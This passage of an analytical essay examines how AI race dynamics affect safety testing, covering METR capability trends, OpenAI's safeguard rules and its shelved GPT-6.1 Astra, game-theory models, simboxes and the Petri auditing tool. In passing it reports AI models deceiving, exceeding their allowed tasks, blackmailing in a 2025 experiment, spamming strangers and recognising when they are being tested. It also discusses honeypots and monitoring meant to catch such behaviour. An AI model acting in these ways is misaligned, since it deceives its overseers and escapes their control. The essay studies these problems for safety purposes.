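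METR measures progress by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks are in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon of the best public models doubles about every 3.6 months. If a study takes t months and the horizon doubles every d months, then by the end of the study the horizon of the best models has grown by a factor of

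2^(t/d)

For a six-month study this is 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2. For a two-month study it is about 1.5.

Progress used to be slower. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) estimates the rate from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, which appears in the table as one doubling every 6.5 months.

| Length of the study | Growth at one doubling per 3.6 months | Growth at one doubling per 6.5 months |
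|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.05 times | 1.02 times |
| Two months | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 1.9 times |
| One year | 10 times | 3.6 times |

At the older rate of progress, the frontier advanced by a factor of 1.9 during a testing window as long as GPT-4's, and at the newer rate it advances that much in about three months and ten days. A company could therefore argue that faster progress justifies cutting the window roughly in half. Cutting it to one week would be much harder to justify on these grounds, because evidence from a two-month study is still fairly current.

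The calculation assumes smooth progress, but progress jumps when new models are released. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the measured time horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve. A researcher who began a two-month study of Opus 4.5 on the day of its release would have had about two weeks to publish the results before they were out of date.

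It also assumes that METR can measure the horizon well, which has become difficult. Cotra, who now works at METR, reports that plausible values for Opus 4.6 ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, a difference equal to about thirteen months of progress at the current rate. The uncertainty about one model was therefore larger than the growth expected during a six-month study. Cotra attributes it to the test having few very long tasks, and to METR having guessed how long a person would need for many of those instead of timing one.

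The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. The frontier would advance by a factor of 3.2 during a six-month study at the old rate and 4.1 at the new one.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam objects that the whole trend misrepresents real work. He compared forecasts built on METR's measure with what OpenAI and Google have published about AI inside their own companies. He reports that, for an 80% success rate, the forecasts give horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts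 implied. If he is right, evidence about how models behave in ordinary office work goes out of date more slowly than the table suggests. His objection applies less to cybersecurity tests, whose tasks are closer to the well-defined problems in METR's collection.

Finally, a model with three times the horizon isn't three times as likely to deceive, and nobody has measured a doubling time for honesty. Some findings stay useful long after the model they came from is replaced, especially findings about a kind of behaviour rather than a rate. The blackmail experiment of 2025 is still useful as a warning, though its percentages describe models that companies have since replaced. But a company deciding whether to release a particular model needs the percentages, which go out of date fastest.

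The age of a safety report also matters less when the model it describes hasn't changed. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, EU rules require OpenAI to reconsider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes what the model can do. Six months is a long time in frontier AI development, but for a model already in use, a change to the model itself is the more urgent risk, and the requirement to revise sooner covers it.

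### What happens to the rules when a rival is careless?

Under OpenAI's framework, if the company can "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released a dangerous system without comparable protection, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of its own models in the same area. It must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to back this up.

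For example, suppose another company releases a model that will help any beginner make a known biological weapon. Strict blocks in ChatGPT would then prevent fewer attacks than before, because anyone who wants such help could get it from the other model, but OpenAI's legitimate users in biology would still face refusals.

A critic can reply that some of the benefit remains, because a second unprotected model gives another chance to anyone who found the first too weak or too hard to get. The first condition is meant to cover this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met, just after a competitor has gained an advantage. The condition about staying more protective is firmer. If two companies both followed it, neither could weaken its safeguards below the other's. But a third company with almost no safeguards would leave both of them plenty of room to loosen theirs.

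The clause concerns safeguards, so it does not directly allow OpenAI to test less. It might shorten testing indirectly, because OpenAI has to check that each required safeguard works and would have fewer to check if fewer were required.

Other developers have attached similar conditions to their safety commitments. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. It would then acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good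 unless other companies adopt them too. It warned that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. This condition is looser than OpenAI's because it doesn't require anyone to confirm that a rival has done something dangerous.

### The model OpenAI held back

AI companies haven't simply become less cautious since the summer of 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that in June the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and to approve access customer by customer. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI itself slowed down its training.

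OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for this. One was the attack. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of the two danger levels in the Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

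*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its work on Astra, stopped about two weeks of the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. It then made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring programs examine the model's internal activity at every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of anything worrying. They add about 20% to the computing a run needs, so a 100-day run would take about 120 days on the same chips. This is an alignment tax, meaning the extra resources needed to make a system safer, and it applies throughout training, whether or not OpenAI releases the model. OpenAI had not monitored the model behind the Hugging Face attack because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated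 what that model could do.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards. Four weeks later, OpenAI shelved a version called GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was allowed to do.

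This is the clearest known case of a leading developer giving up a planned release because of alignment tests. The decision is hard to explain if competition always overrides safety, because customers want agents to be persistent. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

Two facts make it hard to generalize from this case. The delay was short, because OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny. The announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and Beaumont notes that others in the industry were also pushing to slow down at the time. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have shelved the same model a year earlier, when it had no attack to answer for and its rivals were moving at full speed.

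The Financial Times reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### "Always sprinting"

Five days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic explaining why he had left OpenAI. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve launches, according to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese account of the essay.

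Robinson complained more about OpenAI's culture than about any particular rule. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) summarises his view that the company's focus on rapid development makes failures more likely. He argued that iterative deployment guarantees occasional failures, because the company improves its protections in response to problems it finds. He also warned that stronger models were making these failures bigger, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

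He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one person pressing the wrong button can't cause a disaster. In three and a half years, he wrote, he had not met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying or reactors from melting down. Before anyone builds much stronger models, he also wanted researchers to work out how to make sure that models behave safely when nobody is watching. People at OpenAI were too busy rushing to the next launch to consider such large changes.

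OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). It also said it slows down when it needs to, and the shelved model supports that.

This reply doesn't address Robinson's criticism. A company can hold back every model that fails its tests and still leave its staff no time to build better tests or decide what should happen when an alarm goes off. He gave the example of OpenAI, which tightened its protections after the Hugging Face attack, only for them to fail again during a training run. The monitoring raised an alert, but nothing shut the model down automatically, and someone stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later.

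## What does a race do to the developer who tests longer?

Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture for the constant rush to the next launch. Game theorists explain this kind of rush by competition. If a developer loses a lot by finishing second and testing makes it finish later, managers who care about safety may still cut their tests short because they expect a rival to do the same. Researchers have studied this with mathematical models since 2013, and one of them has since helped run an experiment on it with paid volunteers.

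### How long can the leader test?

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. The winner's level of safety is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for every team.

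A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams resent losing to each other. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by going below s − D. It therefore compares two options:

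value of letting the leader win = s × (1 − e)

value of overtaking = just under s − D

The second team stays behind as long as s × (1 − e) is at least s − D, which simplifies to

s ≤ D / e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

With a lead of 0.1 and e = 0.5, the leader can keep a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With e = 1, it can keep only 0.1. If the leader tried a level of 0.5 in the first case, the rival would overtake, because its payoff would be almost 0.4 instead of the 0.25 it would get by staying behind. The leader would then cut its own precautions to get back in front, and the two would keep undercutting each other until the leader reached 0.2. At that point the rival would have to drop to 0.1 to win, and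 winning at that level is worth no more to it than losing.

Both teams would have done better if the leader had taken every precaution and the rival had let it. The leader would have got 1 instead of 0.2, and the rival 0.5 instead of 0.1.

The same formula applies to time spent in simulation. Suppose each month of simulated testing adds the same amount of safety and delays the system by a month. A leader that is L months ahead can test for L/e months. This equals its lead at e = 1 and is twice its lead at e = 0.5, because a less resentful rival would rather lose to a well-tested system than win with a badly tested one.

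At e = 1, a developer running the two-year project from the earlier cost estimates would need a lead of about ten weeks if simulation added 10% to the project's cost, and more than four years if it added 210%. An AI company could plausibly have a ten-week lead, but not a four-year one.

Real testing probably finds the obvious faults first, so a short test may improve safety more than this calculation assumes. That helps the leader, but at e = 1 the leader still can't test for longer than its lead. Some faults also take time to find, as GPT-4's testers discovered two months into their work.

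Build delay adds another difficulty, because a simulation-first project has to guess, years ahead, how big its lead will be.

### More teams and more information

With more than two teams, the leader still has to worry only about the second-place team, but the gap between them is usually smaller. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), so if μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

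More surprisingly, they find that information about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know they are close will each cut corners on safety to get ahead of the other. If neither knows who is ahead or by how much, each has an even chance of winning, so cutting corners mostly adds danger to a win the team might have had anyway.

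Complete ignorance is always the safest case in the model, but which of the other two is safer can vary. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Adding teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many rivals.

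AI companies know a good deal about how capable their rivals are, because evaluators publish scores for every major model. The result is only about this kind of knowledge, so it doesn't show that evaluators should stop publishing. Armstrong and colleagues didn't model what happens when teams can check how careful a rival has been, which might lead them to take fewer risks.

### When everyone would gain from being careful

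The teams in that model each decide once. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), teams decide again every round. A team that plays safe pays a small cost that round and moves at speed 1. A team that plays unsafe avoids the cost and moves faster, at speed v. Both earn a little from their products along the way, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

Unsafe teams run two risks. The first is a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned, which has probability p for a team that is always unsafe and p/2 for a team that is unsafe half the time. The second is that somebody discovers that the team is unsafe, in which case it earns nothing from its products in that round.

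Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better. Some teams are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

In one of their cases the prize is 10,000 and a safe team needs 100 rounds to reach it, so the prize is worth 100 a round. Product income is only 4 a round, shared between the two teams, so it hardly matters. Unsafe teams are one and a half times as fast, and p is 0.6. Leaving out the small sums, each team gets the following on average per round:

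| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe team | 50 | 0 |
| Unsafe team | 60 | 30 |

An unsafe team racing a safe one wins the whole prize in two-thirds of the time a safe team would need. That is worth 150 a round, but the unsafe team has only a 40% chance of keeping it, so it earns 60 on average. A team earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does, so unsafe play spreads, and the teams end up with 30 each instead of the 50 each they would get if both were safe.

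This happens over a wide band of risk. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when

p > 1 − 1/v

but safe play spreads through the population only when

p > 1 − 1/(3v)

At v = 1.5 the limits are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, everyone would gain if all teams were safe, but unsafe teams take over. With five teams in each race, the upper limit rises to 0.94 because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones.

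Threatening to retaliate doesn't help in a short race. If its rival cuts corners from the start, a team that starts safe and then copies the rival falls half a step behind in the first round and never catches up.

The risk of exposure doesn't help much either, because a team that is found out loses some product income but can still win the prize. Han and colleagues get the same result for short races even if the team loses its product income for good. In practice, exposure can also end a team's chance at the prize, as it did for Cruise, which lost its permits and later its funding after its 2023 crash.

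These formulas also show what would change if simulation took fewer resources. Here the careful team develops in simulation, the careless team builds directly, and p is the careless team's chance of losing everything.

| Extra time needed in simulation | Both would gain from simulation if p is above | Simulation spreads if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 67% |
| 10% | 9% | 70% |
| 50% | 33% | 78% |
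| 210% | 68% | 89% |

The first row is Cannell's estimate for a project with 50 training runs, if the extra computing becomes extra time. Even then, simulation spreads only if direct developers have a two-in-three chance of losing everything, and few of them believe their odds are that bad. The teams in this model are equally skilled, so the faster one takes the whole prize even if it is only slightly faster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team with a lead can absorb a short delay. Cannell's argument that simulation needs little extra computing therefore helps a developer who is ahead much more than one who is level with a rival.

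Han and colleagues probably underestimate the value of safety because they measure welfare by what the racing teams earn, which leaves out harm to the public. They also measure it per round, so a race counts as more valuable just for ending sooner. If the teams cared only about the size of the prize, two safe teams would do better than two unsafe ones at almost any level of risk.

How often teams play unsafe also depends on who competes with whom. In the original model, any team may race any other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) found in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* that unsafe play became much less common in networks where a few teams have many rivals and most have only a few. Placing the teams on a grid, where each has the same number of neighbours, changed almost nothing. The few companies at the front of AI all compete with one another,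 which looks more like the original model, so the drop in unsafe play may not apply to them.

### An experiment with small prizes

Real people don't always behave like the teams in a model. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose either a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, or an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5 steps and earned more tokens. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

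The player who had gone furthest won 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied took 50 each. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that depended on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had made unsafe moves half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

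The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play safer when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected unsafe play to depend on people's general willingness to take risks, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles.

The data supported neither. From the second round on, players made unsafe choices about 56% of the time in both groups, and the gambles didn't predict which players made those choices.

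The rules may explain part of the first result. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who are always safe get 59 tokens each, while two who are always unsafe can expect about 7. But a player who makes one unsafe move against a rival who is always safe wins by half a step, with only a 10% chance of a setback, and can expect about 99. So even players in the high-risk group had a strong incentive to be slightly unsafe. The same incentive to undercut a rival drives down safety in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

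After seeing the first results, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10%. This group played unsafe 64% of the time, more than the other groups. The difference was not statistically significant in the main regressions, which covered 338 participants and controlled for age, sex, nationality and choice of gamble. The groups also differed in nationality. South Africans made up more than two-thirds of the 10% group and less than a quarter of the 60% group.

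Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had done so. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of playing unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after a rival's unsafe move, which means about 70% of the time for someone who would otherwise do so half the time. The link was weaker, and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance, in the kind of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others.

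The finding about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is less certain. In the most detailed regression, when both players had just played safe, those who were behind were more likely to play unsafe, but this result only just reached statistical significance. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates suggest that those who were behind were less likely to play unsafe. In a simpler regression, players who were ahead played unsafe slightly more often.

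These are all correlations. A player's choice depends on the whole race so far, so what looks like a response to a rival's last move may be a response to something earlier. Every participant also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much unsafe play the competition caused without a comparison group of participants working alone.

The researchers also built a model of the game with four simple strategies. The most successful strategy was to start unsafe and then copy the rival when the maximum risk was 60%, and to start safe and then copy when it was 90%. The researchers chose these strategies after seeing how people had played, so the model's rough match with the data is weak evidence for the model.

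These results may not apply to firms. The players were anonymous, the prize was £2, and nobody outside the game could get hurt. A chief executive has a board, regulators and employees who may resign, and it isn't clear whether higher stakes would make a chief executive more careful or more desperate. The players could also see their rival's last move and accumulated risk. AI companies can see when a competitor releases a model, but they usually have to guess how well it was tested.

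The experiment suggests checking whether a company shortens its tests after learning that a competitor has done so. OpenAI has planned for a similar situation, with a rule for adjusting its safeguards when a rival is careless.

### Does safety always cost speed?

All of these models assume that a careful developer is slower. One commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, doubted this. The commenter argued that teams would need some safety for their AI to be effective in the real world, so they would have a reason to provide it even in a race.

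The commenter is right about many everyday faults. In Bottleneck Labs' trial, for example, Qwen 3.8 spammed strangers and got its email account blocked. Accidents can also slow a company down, as they did at Uber and Cruise. Han and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe behaviour might make the race longer, but their model leaves out this effect.

Other precautions do have downsides, such as OpenAI's new monitoring of its training runs and exercises in respecting limits, which Anthropic left out of Mythos 5. Customers notice quickly when an agent spams people or crashes a car, but they may never notice that it would behave badly in a situation that comes up once in a million tasks.

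Suppose we change Armstrong and colleagues' model so that a product needs a safety level of 0.5 just to work, and no team gains speed by going lower. With a lead of 0.1 and e = 1, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.6 instead of 0.1, because the rival can't go below 0.5 without ruining its own product. The race then affects only the precautions that customers wouldn't miss, which include most of what Cannell wanted a simbox to test.

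### Would a racing company build a realistic simulation?

In the models, a developer can choose how much testing to pay for, but a simulation good enough to fool a capable AI may cost more than any company in a race will pay.

In one online discussion, a supporter of simulated testing proposed training AI on carefully controlled synthetic data and filling its world with honeypots, which are staged chances to deceive people or seize power. If the honeypots looked just like real situations, an AI that misbehaved couldn't know whether it was being tested. The supporter thought this needed a lot of engineering but no new scientific insight.

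A sceptic replied that many methods might work if companies were cautious enough and put enough time and money into them, but that the companies were racing each other and China. By the time it mattered, the AI would be doing research in the company's data centres and advising the president. A simulation would have to be convincing enough that even an AI in that position suspected it might be in one. The sceptic expected companies to do much less work than that would require. The supporter agreed that racing would make the outcome worse, but put the chance of success at 20% to 50% even if some companies skipped precautions. Both of them would consider those odds terrible.

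Cannell had a similar argument about simboxes with a critic who expected developers to train on huge amounts of modern text whatever the risks. Cannell answered that this amounted to expecting them not to test their alignment designs at all. He asked whether the critic thought testing was unnecessary or just thought the leading teams wouldn't care. If testing was necessary, he argued, any workable plan had to include it. The critic pointed to economic incentives and noted that OpenAI had already built WebGPT, a model that could use the web. Cannell replied that existing momentum was no reason to stay on a course heading for disaster.

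This is a good argument for testing but a poor prediction of what companies will do. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team knows exactly how dangerous its system is and would like to be safer, but competition pushes it to take the risk anyway. Developers can also test a finished model in a sandbox, as most of them now do, without giving up modern text during training. A sandbox test can't rely on the model's ignorance, as Cannell's design was meant to, but it requires developers to give up far less.

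The sceptic's forecast has been only partly right. Companies in a race have been willing to pay for simulated workplaces, because practising there makes agents better at their jobs. Safety testers may therefore get some of the realism they need at little extra cost, since a simulated office good enough for training is also a good place for a honeypot.

But a training environment needs realism only where it improves the product. A model can learn to issue refunds in a simulated office it recognises as fake. Making that office convincing enough to test the model's honesty takes extra work that customers won't see. Researchers have built a simulation that convincing for a coding job inside an AI company, but nobody has built one for an AI that runs a data centre or advises a government, which is the case the sceptic had in mind.

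### Is there a finish line?

The pressure to cut corners is greatest when one winner takes everything. Han and colleagues show how much this matters by lengthening the race to a million rounds, so that the prize is worth only a hundredth of a token per round while products still earn 4. At a disaster risk of 0.6, which led every team to be unsafe in the short race, safe teams now do better than unsafe ones. Safe teams can spread even when the risk is so low that everyone would earn more by cutting corners.

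People disagree about whether AI has a finish line. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *AGI*, lists many competitions, for researchers, customers, new markets and military uses, and notes that competition can also drive innovation. A company can lose one of these competitions and win another. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the US government for treating AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor, and argues that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance.

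*The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign-policy institute oiip, partly disagrees. It distinguishes two races and argues that for the United States and China, AI really is first-past-the-post, because so much depends on having the best models, the most computing power and the best people. Other countries, it argues, can only choose whom to depend on.

The market so far looks more like the long race, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models at the same time. OpenAI may have lost some sales by shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but it kept its place in the market.

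This could change if companies come to believe that one of them is about to build a system that improves itself too fast for anyone to catch up. Winning would then be worth far more than ordinary sales, and the companies would be in the short race even if they were wrong. Developers may therefore be most tempted to skip tests when their systems are most dangerous.

### Can talk of a race start one?

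In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) separate the risks of an actual race from the risks of describing AI development as one. They warn that both the race and the talk of one could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They think the talk has some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

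The formula D/e shows how talk alone could reduce safety, because a team acts on how large it believes its lead is and how much it would hate to lose. If speeches about a hostile rival raise e from 0.5 to 1, a leader with a lead of 0.1 cuts its safety from 0.2 to 0.1, although nobody's technology has changed. Similarly, at e = 0.5, a leader who has heard that its lead is only 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, when its real lead of 0.3 would allow 0.6.

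Overconfidence makes this worse. *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?*, a 2022 post about testing AI in a sealed environment, warns that managers may order an early release merely because they perceive a race. A company that overrates its own safety work will see a large advantage in going first, and more realistic competitors then have to choose between releasing too early and being too late. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, everyone knows the true odds, so no team can be overconfident. If the second team wrongly thought its rushed system had a 30% chance of working instead of 10%, it would overtake a leader it should have let stay ahead.

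People have also used the idea of a race to argue against mandatory testing. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal.

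Transformer doubts that China is racing towards AGI. China's main AI strategy, AI+, concentrates on spreading AI through ordinary industries and doesn't mention AGI. Its latest five-year plan says only that the country will explore ways to develop general AI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool computing power for it. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they want to build AGI, but they have spent far less than the American companies. This is reasonable evidence about government policy, though a government can change its plans quickly, and a rival that spends less may still be close behind.

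The article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it isn't independent support for the 2018 warning. The essays in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* also warn that the image of an arms race can become self-fulfilling, but they aren't independent either, because they come from a project at Cambridge, where Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked. The worry is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of the pressure on developers comes from talk of an arms race.

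Some of that pressure would remain even if talk of a race with China stopped. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and researchers, and they can see one another's releases. A manager at any of them could still worry that a month of extra testing will let a competitor launch first.

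## What would let careful testing keep pace?

A manager who fears that a month of testing will let a competitor launch first would worry less if the tests took a day, or if the competitor had to wait a month too. Researchers have tried to speed up testing by sharing simulations and by having AI models run them. Politicians and company leaders have argued about how to make everyone wait.

### One simulated world for several developers

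Developers could share the text that a simbox's inhabitants learn from, which is probably the simbox's largest cost. *A way to make solving alignment 10.000 times easier*, a 2023 post, proposes building perhaps three very large open-source simboxes instead of one for every project. People would write the simulated world's books with help from language models, and adapt real texts on subjects such as logic and mathematics. Three other people would check each text, because one reference to the outside world could ruin the experiment.

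The post suggests that spending billions of dollars on this would be reasonable. Checking the text alone could cost $1 billion, about twice the estimated cost of Grok 4's training run. That assumes three people each read 300 billion tokens, the amount GPT-3 trained on, at 300 tokens a minute, for a total of 50 million hours at $20 an hour.

Sharing the computing needed to produce the data would reduce build delay. The table uses the earlier example of a two-year project with 20 training runs. In that example, simulation adds 10% to the computing required before counting the data, and producing the data takes as much computing as 40 training runs. The table assumes that computing determines how long the project takes and that the developers pool their chips to produce the data.

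| Who pays for the data | Added cost for each developer | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| One developer | 210% | More than 4 years |
| Three developers | 77% | 18 months |
| Ten developers | 30% | 7 months |
| Nobody, because the data already exist | 10% | 10 weeks |

A leading company might be able to spare ten weeks. But somebody would have to build the simulated world years in advance, and because it would be open source, a company that had contributed nothing could still use it. A government or a charity is therefore a more likely funder than a company in a race.

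A mistake in a shared world would also affect every developer who used it. If a modern idea slipped past the checkers, as several slipped past talkie's filters, it could spoil all of their tests. Building three worlds limits the damage, and the post argues that some variety would improve the chances of success.

A commenter was more worried about what happens at the end, when the AI learns that its world was fake and that its makers destroyed every earlier AI that behaved differently. In reply, the post's author proposed adding tests in which human-controlled characters lie to AIs, insult them and kill some of them. The developers would then see whether the rest stayed obedient after becoming more powerful than those characters. The author admits that this might be very cruel. It would at least test whether AIs seek revenge, but the mistreatment could also cause them to hold a grudge.

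Sharing a simbox wouldn't help today's leading companies much, because their models learn about computers and AI testing from the internet. But those companies can share tests.

### Letting one model test another

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that uses one AI model to test another. A researcher writes a short description of a scenario, such as a user in a manic episode who wants praise. An "auditor" model invents the details, plays the user, and makes up the results when the model under test uses a tool. It can rewind the conversation and try something else. Afterwards, a "judge" model scores the conversation for deception, flattery and other faults.

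Petri came with 111 scenarios, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) increased the number to 181. Anthropic ran each scenario with two different auditors, producing 362 conversations per model tested. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the guide to the current version, a full run typically takes a few hours. A person would need weeks to write and play 181 scenarios by hand.

The guide warns that the bill for using the models is "non-trivial", but it is small compared with the cost of training. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a different auditing tool whose basic audits took several minutes and cost about $1 each. If a Petri conversation cost ten times as much, 181 of them would still cost less than $2,000. In *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), Petri averaged about 717,000 tokens per run, 1.7 times as many as a simpler tool, mainly because its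 auditor does more work.

Automated tests shorten release delays and help with outdated evidence, since outsiders can test a new model on the day it comes out. In May 2026, Anthropic handed its AI test tool, Petri, to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic said it wanted people to see the results as neutral. The handover doesn't give testers more access, though. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the number of requests the model's provider allows is usually what limits testing speed. Outside testers also complain about this limit.

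A more basic weakness is that models can often tell that a Petri scenario is invented. For version 2.0, Anthropic rewrote many scenarios and added a program that sends implausible messages back to the auditor for revision. Together, these changes produced a median drop of 47% in how often Claude models showed awareness of being tested. But they also made the chances to misbehave less obvious, and some models scored well because they didn't notice them, not because they resisted the temptation.

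Using real materials also helps make tests realistic. In March 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment in which the auditor received instructions, tool descriptions and code from real use. In tests for cheating, the test then seemed more realistic than a record of real use 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6%. The models cheated about as often as in the less realistic tests, which is mildly reassuring about those tests.

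*Improving audit realism with inference time compute* describes two further methods that together tripled the realism score. In one, a model repeatedly criticises and rewrites the auditor's messages. The other puts the model under test inside real coding software. Repeated rewriting takes more computing, and the team saved money by running the larger experiments in the full paper, *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), on only 50 of 149 suitable scenarios. According to *Measuring eval awareness*, the realism score is also fragile, and it isn't clear whether judges should see one record at a time or two side by side.

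People also still do some of the work. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* notes that a convincing simulated world often needs a detailed description written by hand, and tries to automate that step. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) avoids inventing the start of the scenario by having an auditor continue a real, public coding session for several turns.

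Running more conversations doesn't always produce much more evidence. For *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), researchers trained several versions of GPT-4.1 on differently filtered data and put each through 1,500 Petri audits, covering 15 kinds of fault with 100 scenarios each. The average scores, on a ten-point scale, all fell between 2.82 and 3.04. Scenarios about the same fault tend to get similar scores, so 1,500 audits are worth fewer than 1,500 independent ones. A standard formula for the equivalent number is

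n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

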